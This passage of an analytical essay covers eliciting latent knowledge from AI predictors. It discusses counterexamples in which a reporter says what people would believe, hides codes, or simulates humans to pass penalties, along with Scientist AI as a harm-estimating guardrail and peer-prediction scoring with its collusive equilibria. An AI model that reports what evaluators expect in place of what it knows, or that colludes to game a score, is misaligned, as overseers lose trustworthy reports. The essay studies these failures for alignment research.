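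Another model could compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it, keeping enough to answer questions but not enough to reconstruct the picture. The simulator would then lack the information it needs. But the compressor could do the simulating itself, by working out what people would believe, choosing a set of answers that fits those beliefs, and storing only a short code for the answers. This could be even more compact than an honest summary, because it discards everything in the predictor's state that means nothing to people. The most obvious way to do this requires listing every possible world, which is far too slow, so the counterexample also assumes that a fast enough shortcut exists. The Alignment Research Center expects that in practice the best compressor would translate directly in some places and simulate people in others.

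### What the counterexamples have in common

Most of the counterexamples to the penalties assume that simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating the predictor's concepts. A simulator can then include an extra mechanism, such as a hidden code or a check on the predictor, and still be simpler and faster than an honest reporter. Combining several penalties may not be enough for the same reason, since a simulator with a large enough advantage could include several such mechanisms.

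The assumption could be true, which is enough for a worst-case argument. But it is not obviously true of any particular AI system, and if translation is simple, even a basic penalty on complexity might work. The contest counterexamples based on elaborate codes and on compression require further assumptions about what a reporter can compute easily. Penalties on computation time and inconsistency might still work even in the worst case, because the worst-case analysis does not show that cheating is always easier than honesty.

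Machine-learning researchers commonly hope that developers could make a model honest while it is simple and keep it honest as it grows. In the contest version of this idea, developers train a series of increasingly capable predictors, each with its own reporter, and penalise only the change from one reporter to the next. Small updates to an honest translation might then always incur a smaller penalty than a switch to simulating people. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a predictor that develops a new way of modelling the world alongside the old one. The reporter then needs a second translation from scratch, and it may incur a smaller penalty by simulating people whenever the predictor uses the new model. Whether the proposal works depends on how gradually a real model's concepts change during training, which researchers could presumably study.

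Training also doesn't have to favour a reporter that is honest as a whole. Christiano and colleagues would be pleased even if the reporter that training favours only contained an honest translation as one of its parts, because developers might then be able to extract it. If they had to deploy a powerful system at short notice, they would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and treat a plan as suspicious if *any* of them reported tampering. A reporter that does well in training but fails on new cases will most likely fail by saying what people would believe, so even a single alarm deserves attention. This method stops working if the developers train any of the reporters to raise alarms, or to disagree for the sake of variety.

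With this approach, only one of the reporters has to notice a given problem. The authors thought such a combination could plausibly work in practice when the only difficulty is that the predictor has unfamiliar concepts. They thought it would almost certainly fail in models large enough to run their own searches or learning processes internally, because those processes could acquire knowledge that the reporters had never learned to translate.

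## The case for scoring hidden facts as explanations of the data

Better data and penalties both start with a reporter trained on questions that people could already answer. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2018, wants to train a model on unanswered questions as well. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build a system called Scientist AI. Scientists judge a hypothesis about something they can't see by how well it explains what they can see, and Scientist AI would learn about hidden facts in the same way. Its developers could train the probability it assigns to a claim without knowing whether the claim is true.

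*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design and the argument for trusting it. The design centers on a Predictor that takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, with a probability of 0.05. No evaluator grades these answers, so training does not directly reward the Predictor for saying what an evaluator would like to hear. But most of its evidence is still text that people wrote.

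### Turning claims into evidence

Much of what people write is false, but it is true that they wrote it. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Ptolemy, who was wrong that the Sun revolves around the Earth but did say so. Before training, a program would therefore convert every text into one of two kinds of record. A *factual observation* is a direct measurement, the output of a program that somebody ran, or a proven statement. Everything else becomes a *communication act*, which records who said what, where and when. The claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward would enter the data only as a statement on the Flat Earth Society's website in 2025.

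Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with pages saying that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model trained on those pages would learn to say the same. Scientist AI should instead learn more about the people who write such pages, without necessarily agreeing with them.

A model trained only on communication acts might still learn nothing except what people say. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that whenever a record states that author A wrote X, the model includes "X is true" among the hidden variables it uses to explain the record. A component called the Explainer proposes other explanations, such as that A wanted to sell something. The Predictor gives each of these statements a probability, and training adjusts the probabilities to explain the records better. Bengio told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in April 2026 that this forces the network to commit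 to a probability for every claim. That includes claims about psychology or history, where the data contain little except what people have said.

Users can then ask for the probability of "X is true". If they instead ask whether somebody would write X, they get the kind of answer an ordinary language model gives.

The ideal answers come from Bayes' rule. Let D_n stand for the n records, and P₀ for the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would start from, which favour causal models with short descriptions. The target for a statement y in a context x is

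P_n(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D_n).

Training has to minimise an objective that is zero only when the Predictor gives these probabilities for every query. Like a strictly proper score, the objective has only one best set of answers, but those answers can be wrong if the data are misleading. Training also must not depend on what happens after people act on an answer, so that it can't reward a forecast for helping to make itself come true. Bengio and colleagues specify what the objective and the conversion of text have to achieve, but leave finished algorithms for later.

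### Two guards and a theft

Suppose two guards keep separate logs of the vault, and thieves take the diamond on 10% of nights. After a theft, each guard writes "the diamond is gone" with probability 0.8. On a safe night, each writes it by mistake with probability 0.05. Their errors are independent, as they might be if each looked through a different window.

A theft occurs and both guards report it on 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 6.4% of nights. The diamond is safe but both guards report a theft on 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.225% of nights. If both guards log "gone", the probability of a theft is therefore 0.064 / (0.064 + 0.00225), or about 97%.

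| Who writes "gone" | Share of nights | Probability of a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Both guards | 6.6% | 97% |
| Only one guard | 11.8% | 27% |
| Neither guard | 81.6% | 0.5% |

If one guard copied the other's log, the second entry would add no evidence, and the probability of a theft would be only 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045) = 64%. For the same reason, the model need not assign a high probability to a falsehood that appears on thousands of websites if it can infer that the sites copied each other.

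Nobody tells the model on which nights there was a theft, but including thefts helps it to forecast the logs. Each guard writes "gone" on 12.5% of nights. If the logs were unrelated, both guards would write it on only 1.6% of nights, but they do so on 6.6%. Adding a hidden variable that influences both logs lowers the average logarithmic loss from 0.754 to 0.679 a night.

However, the improvement doesn't depend on the variable's name. A model could use the words "the diamond is gone" for the safe nights and assume that the guards usually write the opposite of the truth. It would forecast the logs exactly as well, so matching the words to the right variable requires something other than these logs.

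### Withholding and lying

Bengio (2025) argues in the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that such a system might withhold what it knows but would not lie. He treats the Predictor as a classifier that answers "true" if its probability is close to 1, "false" if it is close to 0, and "unknown" otherwise. It learns from statements whose truth is certain, and most of the other statements it could be certain about are ones it can deduce from these. A very capable model might deduce far more than people can. In the worst case, Bengio says, it would report only what people could have deduced and answer "unknown" to everything else. But if it had enough data and computation, people could trust its "true" and "false" answers.

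Many important questions, such as whether an action will cause harm, have no certain answer. Bengio would ask instead whether the ideal probability of harm lies in a given range, such as 0.9 to 0.95. Given the data and the starting probabilities, that statement is either true or false, so he can apply the same argument to it.

Bengio and colleagues prove a version of the claim about confident answers. With a margin of 0.1, the Predictor fails on a query if it gives a probability above 0.95 when the ideal one is below 0.9, or below 0.05 when the ideal one is above 0.1. They prove that such failures become vanishingly rare among users' queries as computation grows. But they assume that the Predictor's answers to those queries converge to the ideal ones. The result then follows simply because every failure involves a gap of more than 0.05 between the two probabilities.

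If the Predictor converged to the ideal probabilities, as the theorem assumes, it would report everything the data imply, so it would not withhold anything either. The theorem therefore does not explain why an imperfect Predictor would tend to output "unknown" rather than make confident mistakes, and that tendency remains a hope about how training generalises.

If the hope is justified, the Predictor could be useful without revealing everything it knows. LawZero wants to use it first as a guardrail that estimates the harm another AI system's proposed action could do and blocks the action if the risk is too high. In the vault, people could reject any plan unless the Predictor confidently predicted that the diamond would still be there. An answer of "unknown" on a tampered night would then protect the diamond as well as "gone" would, though people might also reject many safe plans.

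Bengio's talk and the 2026 paper both acknowledge that this does not fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The paper calls the problem "only partially mitigated" because the Predictor's hidden layers may contain conclusions that never appear in its answers, including some that ordinary language cannot express. Bengio and colleagues expect the Explainer to help with knowledge that the model can put into words. The Predictor checks each statement in an explanation, and training penalises inconsistent probabilities, so a false but plausible rationale should increase the loss.

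They also argue that a dangerous Predictor would have to make many coordinated mistakes. In one example, the Predictor monitors a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to severely harm 100 users, the Predictor would have to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of them. If each mistake had an independent 1% chance, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and their theorem does not assume independence.

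The independence of the mistakes matters, though. If the Predictor treated "this message harms the user" as meaning "a reviewer would notice that this message harms the user", that one misreading could cause all 10,000 mistakes, and they would be as likely as the misreading itself. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a systematic misreading would be dangerous, but they expect it to be rare and point out that training would not reward it for its harmful effects. Whether it is rare depends on how the model's words get their meanings.

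### Two meanings that fit the same texts

Now suppose both guards watch the camera's picture instead of looking through windows. On the 4% of nights when thieves play old footage, both guards see a diamond and have no reason to report a theft. Imagine two models that contain the same causes. In both, the plan determines whether there is a theft and whether old footage plays, these determine the picture, and the picture influences the logs. The models differ only in what "the diamond is gone" refers to. In the factual model it refers to the theft, and in the consensus model it refers to an empty stand in the picture, which is also what the guards would agree on if they compared what they saw.

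The two models give every possible log the same probability. On a tampered night, however, the factual model predicts that the diamond is gone, while the consensus model assigns probability 1 to its still being there. Since their predictions match on everything the evaluators see, no score computed from the logs can favour the factual model.

The guarantee about confident answers doesn't help here. If "the diamond is there" refers to the picture, the ideal probability of that statement is also 1 on a tampered night, and the Predictor has reported it correctly. Bengio and colleagues therefore make the right meaning a separate part of their definition of accuracy. They say a Predictor has *semantic coverage* if it confidently excludes the intended reading of a statement only when the data justify it. If a statement is ambiguous, the Predictor should become less certain.

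More data would rule out the simplest consensus model. If a jeweller reports buying the diamond the next morning, an empty stand in the picture no longer explains everything that people write about the diamond being gone. But their words could still refer to what well-informed sources would eventually agree on. That agreement would differ from the fact only for thefts that nobody ever discovers, and nobody writes about those. Bengio and colleagues require the data to reveal, in the limit, everything that observables could reveal about how the world works. Even that much data would fit both meanings equally well.

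The starting probabilities can break the tie because they favour shorter descriptions, which the theorem of Friedl and colleagues does not rule out. Suppose each extra bit of description halves a model's starting probability, and only these two meanings are possible. If the consensus meaning takes ten more bits than the factual one, it gets a weight of 1/1,025. The ideal answer after an undiscovered theft then gives a probability of about 99.9% that the diamond is gone. If the factual meaning takes ten more bits, that probability is about 0.1%. If the two are equally long, it is 50%, and the evaluators could at least see that the model was unsure.

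### Whether facts are the shorter explanation

Bengio and colleagues make two assumptions to get the factual meaning. One, which they call *factual latent dominance*, is that with enough data, the causal models that best explain the texts will usually give facts about the world a central role. Their main argument for it is that facts cause people's beliefs, which cause what people write. A single fact, such as a chemical compound having a certain property, can explain statements by many authors in many settings. A model without that fact would have to account for each statement separately. Facts also constrain one another, whereas it can be true both that one person said something and that another person denied it.

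These are good reasons to expect the model to represent facts. In the example of the two guards, including a shared cause improves the forecasts of their logs. But the consensus model of the vault also represents the theft. It has the same causes as the factual model under different labels, so the argument about causes does not favour either model.

The other assumption, *adequate natural language semantics*, is about the names. It is that with enough data and computation, the Predictor will learn the meanings of the statements people care about. Ordinary language models already understand language well, and Bengio and colleagues argue that a Predictor trained on the same texts should too. They also point out that the words in "X is true" are the same words authors use when they claim X. The meaning of those words has to fit paraphrases, translations, measurements, contradictions and logical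 consequences across the whole dataset. Giving the words a different meaning in one place would require extra description to explain the exception. Because language builds new statements from familiar parts, a meaning learned this way should carry over to statements the model has never seen.

This probably rules out crude errors, such as swapping "gone" and "there", because the swap would make nonsense of every other text about diamonds. It may not rule out the consensus meaning. What well-informed people would agree on usually stays consistent under translation and logical inference, and it fits published measurements because such people would accept those measurements. As with the human simulator, a model that already predicts what people write may need little extra description to refer to their agreement.

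Comparing answers to many questions might expose the consensus meaning, just as it might expose a human simulator. But a set of beliefs can be perfectly consistent and still omit a method of tampering that nobody has thought of.

Some critics doubt that the model could learn the right causes, because it doesn't run experiments during training. If two things tend to occur together, either could cause the other, or something else could cause both. Others reply that causes generally come before their effects, and that people are usually right about the causes they describe. Bengio and colleagues build in the order of events, and their data can include experiments other people ran. They accept that some causal models will remain impossible to tell apart, and that the Predictor should then spread its probability over them. Relying on people's descriptions of causes would not help with tampering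 that people don't know about.

Critics also object that researchers have tried for decades to build a formal language that maps onto reality, without success. Scientist AI largely avoids this problem by using ordinary language, but its design then depends more heavily on the assumption about meaning.

Bengio seems to agree that this is a weak point. When asked at his talk which part of the programme might prove hardest, he named the possibility that the meanings of hidden variables drift during training. He said he had arguments against this but could not completely rule it out. He suggested testing whether the variables mean what an ordinary language model would take them to mean. That test could detect strange meanings, but an ordinary language model has learned from what people say, so a variable with the consensus meaning might well pass.

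Bengio and colleagues say developers should test both assumptions in any real system. They propose comparing the Predictor's answers to "X is true" and "somebody would write X", and checking that its answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation. These tests could show that the model distinguishes truth from what a particular author would say. To test whether it also distinguishes truth from what all well-informed authors would agree on, researchers would need cases where they know those authors are wrong. They might, for example, create a small artificial world, write texts from the viewpoint of observers who all share a blind spot, and train a model on those texts alone. The results might not carry over to much larger models, but they would bear directly on the disputed question.

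### Indirect evidence from language models

No published work seems to have tested either assumption in a Scientist AI system by late November 2026. The papers on LawZero's research page included the original proposal, a non-technical overview and a study of whether language models notice disturbances to their internal activity. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published that month, reported that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the early versions would be "scrappy" and would probably not satisfy all the conditions of his mathematical results.

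Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, reports an experiment that bears on whether correct information is easier to compress. He trained small, ordinary language models on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured how much probability a model gave to the correct solution compared with all the wrong ones his program could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution a probability of 50%.

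When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59%, and smaller models showed no preference for it. When the errors in each type of problem all followed one false rule, the correct solution got between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on model size. It fell short of 50% because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. In larger models, of up to about 3 billion parameters, the correct solution fell from 55% to 43% when the model could learn which wrong answer to expect. The correct solution did beat one false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication. Krestnikov also designed two experiments to show that compression caused the preference for correct answers, but neither showed this.

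The experiment is only an indirect test of Scientist AI. Krestnikov's models were not given the author of each solution, and they had no separate variable for whether it was correct. When half the solutions are wrong, a model that predicts text well should assign about half the probability to wrong solutions, which attributing claims to their authors is meant to avoid. The results still count against the general idea that training filters out falsehoods because they are harder to compress. Random errors are hard to compress, but consistent falsehoods may not be, and the consensus meaning is consistent.

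Models also might not use the labels that separate facts from claims. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained language models on invented documents about false facts, each document carrying a notice that it was false. The models easily recognised the documents as untrustworthy when asked directly, but training on them still made the models believe the false facts more. The notices weakened this effect, but clear signs of falsehood made much difference only for the most egregious false facts.

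Scientist AI might do better because it would see labels from the start of training and would have to estimate the truth of each claim separately. Bengio and colleagues specify that it should not start from an existing language model, but they suggest that experiments with adapted language models could provide early evidence for the design. Bengio has also mentioned adapting language models for small demonstrations. Those prototypes would be the most likely to have the problem, since they would already have been trained on a great deal of unlabeled text.

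## The case for scoring reports against other reports

Scientist AI would learn about hidden facts from texts that nobody has graded. For more than twenty years, economists have studied the related problem of how to reward people for honest answers that nobody can check. For example, website owners may ask customers whether a restaurant served good food, and researchers may ask people whether they have ever texted while driving. The askers never learn the truth, but they have answers from several people. In *peer prediction*, they score each person's report by how well it helps to predict somebody else's.

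Peer prediction adds other agents' reports to what the evaluators see. If those reports depend on the latent fact, a forecaster who knows the fact can predict them better, and a score can reward her for revealing it. Whether this works therefore depends largely on what the other agents know and choose to say.

### Why agreement is the wrong thing to reward

Paying people simply for giving the same answer can encourage them to lie. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) give an example in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. Half of all products are good. A good product pleases 85% of buyers and a bad one pleases 45%. A disappointed buyer still thinks there is a 54% chance that the next buyer will be pleased. If she is paid for matching the next buyer's answer, she will say that she was pleased too.

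Under their method, she reports only what she experienced. The evaluators use her report to forecast what another buyer, the *reference rater*, will report, and apply a proper score to that forecast. If she admits her disappointment, they forecast a 54% chance that the reference rater was pleased, which is what she believes. If she lies, they forecast 71%. Her expected Brier loss is 0.249 if she is honest and 0.280 if she lies.

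A false report adds more to a rater's expected loss when the signals are more informative. Suppose a hidden quality is equally likely to be good or bad, and each of two raters sees a signal that matches it 80% of the time. If one rater sees "good", the other has a 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 chance of seeing "good" too. If she reports "good", the evaluators forecast 0.68 and her expected loss is 0.68 × 0.32, or about 0.218. If she reports "bad", they forecast 0.32, which adds (0.68 − 0.32)² to her expected loss and raises it to about 0.347.

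This works in general. If the reference rater is honest, her report is an observable outcome like the next day's weather, so a strictly proper score gives another rater her highest expected score only when the forecast matches her beliefs. Honesty is therefore a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only her own behaviour. The proof also requires that different signals lead to different forecasts of the reference rater's report, and Miller and colleagues show that this condition fails only by coincidence.

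The evaluators can also use the score to pay for effort. A rater who doesn't look at the product has an expected loss of 0.282 whichever answer she gives, and looking lowers it by about 0.065 per product. If looking takes a dollar's worth of her time, the evaluators have to pay a little over $15 per point of Brier loss she avoids. Multiplying all the payments by a constant doesn't affect the incentive to be honest.

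### Asking for the forecast as well

To compute these forecasts, the evaluators must know how often good and bad products produce each signal. They can estimate this from past ratings on a busy website, but probably not for a question that nobody has asked before. The *Bayesian truth serum*, which the economist Dražen Prelec published in 2004, avoids the problem by asking people for forecasts too. Each respondent gives her own answer and estimates what share of respondents will give each possible answer. Her answer earns

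ln(share who gave this answer / geometric mean of the shares people forecast for it).

If 60% of people give an answer that they forecast 40% would give, that answer scores ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. An answer given by 30% and forecast at 20% scores the same, so holding a minority opinion is not a disadvantage in itself. The other part of the score compares the respondent's forecast with the actual shares using a logarithmic score, which gives her a reason to forecast honestly as well.

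The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who liked a film usually expects it to be more popular than someone who hated it does. She therefore expects the average forecast, which includes the forecasts of people who hated it, to underestimate how common her honest answer is.

Suppose a large number of raters each see a signal that is right 80% of the time. If the quality is good, 80% of raters see "good" and forecast that 68% will say "good", while the other 20% see "bad" and forecast 32%. The geometric mean of these forecasts is about 0.585. The answer "good" scores ln(0.8/0.585), or 0.31, and by a similar calculation "bad" scores −0.62. If the quality is bad, the two scores swap. A rater who saw "good" thinks the quality is 80% likely to be good, so she expects to score 0.13 by saying "good" and −0.43 by saying "bad".

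Prelec's proof assumes a *common prior*, meaning that respondents would share the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed if they set aside their own opinion. It also assumes an infinite number of respondents. Frongillo and Waggoner report that Schoenebeck and Yu have since designed a related mechanism that needs only three agents and one question. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapt it to language models and prove that honesty is still an approximate equilibrium when agents have different priors, if there are enough agents and their priors come from the same population.

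The truth serum rewards respondents for reporting what they believe, whether or not it is true. If every respondent learned about the vault from the camera, then on a night when the camera had been tampered with, they would all honestly say the diamond was there, and the score would give them no reason to answer differently.

### Ruling out blind agreement

Honesty is an equilibrium in Miller and colleagues' method, but not the only one. The table gives a rater's expected Brier loss when the signals are right 80% of the time.

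| Her strategy | Other rater is honest | Other rater always says "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Be honest | **0.218** | 0.282 |
| Always say "good" | 0.282 | **0.102** |

If both raters always say "good", neither gains by switching to honesty, and each loses less than half as much as if both were honest. They also avoid the effort of examining the product. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) explain in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that every peer-prediction method has an *uninformative equilibrium* of this kind, because a rater has no reason to base her report on what she saw if nobody else does.

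People don't always end up in such an equilibrium. Gao and colleagues cite three studies in which people reported honestly under peer prediction and one in which they colluded on uninformative answers. Miller and colleagues suggest several defences against collusion. Evaluators can make payments add up to zero, so that raters can't all gain by colluding. They can also choose the reference rater at random after the reports are in, and send an outside expert when the pattern of ratings looks suspicious.

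Another defence is to ask many questions. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, had in mind tasks such as grading students' work or labelling images, where each rater judges many items and some items get several raters. A rater's reward for an item is

(1 if the two raters agree on this item, otherwise 0) − (how often their reports on different items agree).

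The subtracted term estimates how often the raters would agree without looking at the items. Two honest raters agree on the same item 68% of the time and on different items 50% of the time, so each earns 0.18 on average. Two raters who always say "good" agree 100% of the time in both cases and earn nothing. Two raters who toss coins agree 50% of the time in both cases and also earn nothing on average. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that making an effort and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays better. They assume that careful raters are right at least half the time and that careless ones are guessing.

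They also show that occasional ratings from a trusted rater can remove the bad equilibria. Suppose each item has some chance, however small, of also going to a trusted rater who judges it honestly and is right more than half the time. Honest effort is then essentially the only equilibrium, even if the evaluators don't know which rater is the trusted one.

### Paying for information

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, offer a general explanation of why such methods work. They would pay a rater according to the *mutual information* between her reports X and another rater's reports Y. This is a measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

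I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) log [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of reports. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. If two reports are unrelated, their mutual information is 0. If one report settles a question about the other that was previously a coin toss, it is 1 bit.

This payment is a proper score in another form. Before the evaluators hear from the first rater, they can only give the other rater a 50% chance of saying "good", so their expected logarithmic loss is 1 bit. With an honest report from the first rater, they can forecast the other's report with 68% confidence, and their expected loss falls to 0.904 bits. The improvement, about 0.096 bits, is the mutual information between the two reports. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that the expected improvement always equals the mutual information, and they use this to derive Prelec's results more simply.

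Their main theorem follows from the standard result that altering a signal can't make it more informative about something else. If a rater reports the opposite of what she saw on a random 10% of items, the mutual information falls from 0.096 to 0.061 bits. Since no distortion can raise it, honesty is a best response whatever the other raters do, whereas in Miller and colleagues' method it is a best response only if the reference rater is honest.

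To pay people this way, the evaluators have to know how often each pair of reports occurs. Kong and Schoenebeck's proof assumes an infinite number of similar questions in random order, so that the evaluators can count the pairs. Frongillo and Waggoner report that a later mechanism by Kong gives equally strong incentives with a constant number of questions.

Mutual information doesn't depend on what the words mean, so a rater who consistently swaps "good" and "bad" earns as much as an honest one. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's reward, a rater who does this alone earns −0.18, but if both raters do it, they each earn the usual 0.18. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that evaluators who don't know how the signals are distributed can't always reward honesty more than swapping the words. The two guards' logs had the same problem, since agreement between them couldn't show which nights the word "gone" referred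 to. This may not matter much for people or language models who already use the words in the ordinary way, because they would all have to change their usage together and would gain nothing by it.

### Questions that never resolve

Some forecasts can't be scored against an outcome, such as how many people would have died under a policy that nobody adopted. Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed *reciprocal scoring* for such forecasts in 2021. Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of another group of skilled forecasters, and her score depends on how close she gets. If she expects the other group to work hard and to have the same evidence, her best guess at its median should usually be her own best estimate.

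But if she has evidence that the other group may lack, reciprocal scoring gives her a reason to hold some of it back. Suppose the published evidence points to a probability of 10%, and she has found something that raises her own estimate to 40%. She thinks there is a 25% chance that the other group has found it too. Under squared error, she does best to report the forecast she expects from the other group on average, which is 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 10% = 17.5%.

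Bo Waggoner and Yiling Chen proved in 2014 that *output agreement*, in which people earn a reward when their answers match, elicits only *common knowledge*. This is what everybody knows, everybody knows that everybody knows, and so on. For example, if two strangers label the same photograph and score a point when their labels match, a player who recognises a rare breed of dog would do better to type "dog".

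The same thing could happen in the vault. Suppose two readers study the night's plan, and both see a diamond on camera. Each has an independent 40% chance of spotting any tampering, and neither ever raises a false alarm. A reader who spots tampering thinks the other probably missed it and will say "there". If they are rewarded for agreeing, she says "there" too. The other reader would do the same, so neither ever says "gone".

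Miller and colleagues' method solves this problem because it scores a report by how well it helps the evaluators forecast the other reader's report, not by whether the two agree. If the evaluators know these rates, they forecast a 40% chance that the other reader will say "gone" after a report of "gone", and about a 1% chance after a report of "there". A reader who has spotted the tampering believes that the chance is 40%, so she expects a Brier loss of 0.24 if she says "gone" and 0.39 if she says "there". The evaluators could in principle correct reciprocal scores in a similar way, but they would have to know how likely each group is to have the other's evidence, which seems hard to estimate for a one-off question.

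### A rater who knows what the others will miss

In the last example, the reader who spots the tampering doesn't know whether the other reader has too. Suppose instead that she knows the other reader's methods well enough to be sure that the other reader will miss this trick and say "there". Her loss is 0.16 if she says "gone" and almost nothing if she says "there", so she lies. Correcting for a noisy camera failed for the same reason, since the predictor knew in advance which thefts the camera would miss.

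Miller and colleagues discuss this weakness. A rater may know something about the reference rater's likely report that she can't express in her own. She can then improve her score by distorting her report so that the evaluators' forecast comes closer to what she expects. They compare her to an employee in a 1993 model by the economist Canice Prendergast, the "Yes-Man" who tells the boss partly what the boss already thinks. In that model, they say, no scoring function can separate the employee's own judgment from his guess about the boss's.

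Their remedy is to ask for everything that would help predict the other reports. A restaurant critic could rate food, decor and service separately. An economist on a research panel could say how the proposal looks to an economist and how it will look to a computer scientist. In the vault example, the evaluators could ask the reader whether the diamond is there and what the other reader will say.

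Scoring reports against other reports removes the penalty for honesty. The reader can say "the diamond is gone, but the other reader will say it is there", and the evaluators will forecast the other report correctly. But she would get the same score for saying "the diamond is there, and the other reader will say so", because the evaluators would make the same forecast. Her score no longer depends on what she says about the diamond, so she has no reason to lie or tell the truth about it.

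Peer prediction helps little when one model knows much more than every other agent and also knows what they will overlook. A human who only watches the camera is useless as a reference rater if the predictor has foreseen the old footage. It would help to use another model that reads the plan about as well as the predictor and reports honestly, because the predictor then expects that model to report "gone" on tampered nights.

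### The cheap signal

Even if every agent knows the latent fact, they might all report something else. Gao and colleagues point out that people usually see more than one thing about what they judge. A student who grades an essay can notice its length or its spelling mistakes at a glance. These may have little to do with how good the essay is, but other students will notice them too. Dasgupta and Ghosh rule this out by assuming that a careless rater only guesses, and Kong and Schoenebeck assume that whatever she sees is unrelated to what other raters see.

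Suppose both raters also see the same camera reading, which is equally likely to be "good" or "bad" and is unrelated to the hidden quality. The table compares what they can earn for a one-word report.

| What both raters report | Dasgupta and Ghosh's reward | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Always "good" | 0 | 0 bits |
| What each saw privately | 0.18 | 0.096 bits |
| The shared camera reading | 0.50 | 1 bit |

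Reporting the camera reading yields about ten times as much mutual information as reporting the private signals, and it takes no effort. Subtracting the agreement expected by chance doesn't help. The camera reading varies from item to item, so agreement on it still looks like real information.

Gao and colleagues prove that this problem affects every method that uses only the agents' reports and doesn't depend on knowing how the signals are distributed. For each such method, there are situations in which honest reporting is not the equilibrium with the highest reward for every agent. The proof considers two kinds of signal that the method could elicit and assumes that the evaluators want the one with the lower reward. The method can't adjust for this because it has no information about which signal they want. If the signal they want also takes effort to observe, there are situations in which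 every agent strictly prefers to report the other one.

A suitable low-effort signal is almost always available. Gao and colleagues observe that agents who see the same description of an item could put the description through a hash function, which turns any text into a number that looks random. Two models that read the same vault plan could report "there" if it has an even number of steps and "gone" if it has an odd number. If even and odd plans are equally common, this gives them a score of 1 bit a night.

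Two readers who both report what the camera picture shows score about 0.33 bits a night, because it shows an empty stand on only 6% of nights. Two readers who always know whether there is a theft, and say so, score about 0.47 bits, because thefts happen on 10% of nights. So scoring by mutual information would reward honesty more than repeating the picture in this vault, but only because thefts are less predictable than empty stands in the picture. It would be unwise to rely on that elsewhere.

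The existence of a better-paid equilibrium doesn't mean that agents will find it. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's reward, a rater who reports honestly earns 0.18 on items where the other rater is honest and nothing on items where the other repeats the camera. A rater who repeats the camera earns 0.50 when the other does too and nothing otherwise. If the other rater is honest with probability h, honesty pays better when

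0.18h > 0.50(1 − h),

which means that h has to be above about 74%. A group that starts out almost entirely honest has no reason to change, unless its members can coordinate. A group that starts out evenly split would probably drift towards the camera.

### Reporting everything

Kong and Schoenebeck's theorem suggests a reply to the objection about low-effort signals. The camera reading scores highest in the table because a one-word report has no room for both signals. If the evaluators let both raters report the camera reading and their private signals, the mutual information is 1 + 0.096 = 1.096 bits, more than the raters could get by reporting only one of the two. In general, altering a complete report, including by leaving something out, never raises its mutual information with anyone else's report. The honest report is then the complete one, and reporting only a low-effort signal can't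 score higher.

I think this answers the part of the objection about the report's form, but the incentive to include the latent fact can still be weak.

 

If the other rater reports only the camera reading, a rater who adds her private signal to her own report leaves the mutual information between the two reports at exactly 1 bit, so her score does not change. She gains by revealing what she knows about the hidden quality only if someone else's report already depends on it. A group of raters who all leave out the same latent fact could therefore stay in that equilibrium, even though they would all score higher if they all included it.

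The problem is worse when being thorough takes effort. When everyone else is thorough, a rater's private signal adds only 0.096 bits to her score, so the evaluators have to pay enough per bit to make that gain worth her effort. Most of the money then goes toward the camera reading, which the evaluators could have had for free.

A report must be readable as well as complete. Evaluators can list food, decor and service on a restaurant form, but on a form about a vault, they can't list facts they have never thought of. Free-text reports can include such facts, but they can also be written in code, because mutual information stays the same if raters replace clear statements with any wording that preserves the same distinctions. Penalties meant to favor reporters that are useful to a second AI had the same weakness.

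### Occasional checks

Gao and colleagues recommend checking some of the reports against a trusted source instead. Suppose a rater would give up 0.03 points to avoid evaluating an item carefully. On a random share p of items, the evaluators find out the truth and pay her for matching it, minus the agreement expected by chance. On these items she earns 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 if she is careful and honest, and nothing on average if she just reports what the camera shows. On all other items they pay her a flat amount. She then does best by being careful and honest if 0.30p is more than 0.03, so the evaluators need to check just over 10% of items, whatever the other raters do.

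Now suppose the evaluators use Dasgupta and Ghosh's reward on the unchecked items instead of a flat payment. For honesty to pay everyone better than repeating the camera, they need

0.30p + 0.18(1 − p) − 0.03 > 0.50(1 − p),

which requires checking more than 56% of items. Peer prediction makes things worse here because it pays raters for coordinating on the camera, and the checks have to outweigh that payment. Gao and colleagues prove that, under fairly natural conditions, the flat payment never needs more checks than a combination with any of the peer-prediction methods they examined.

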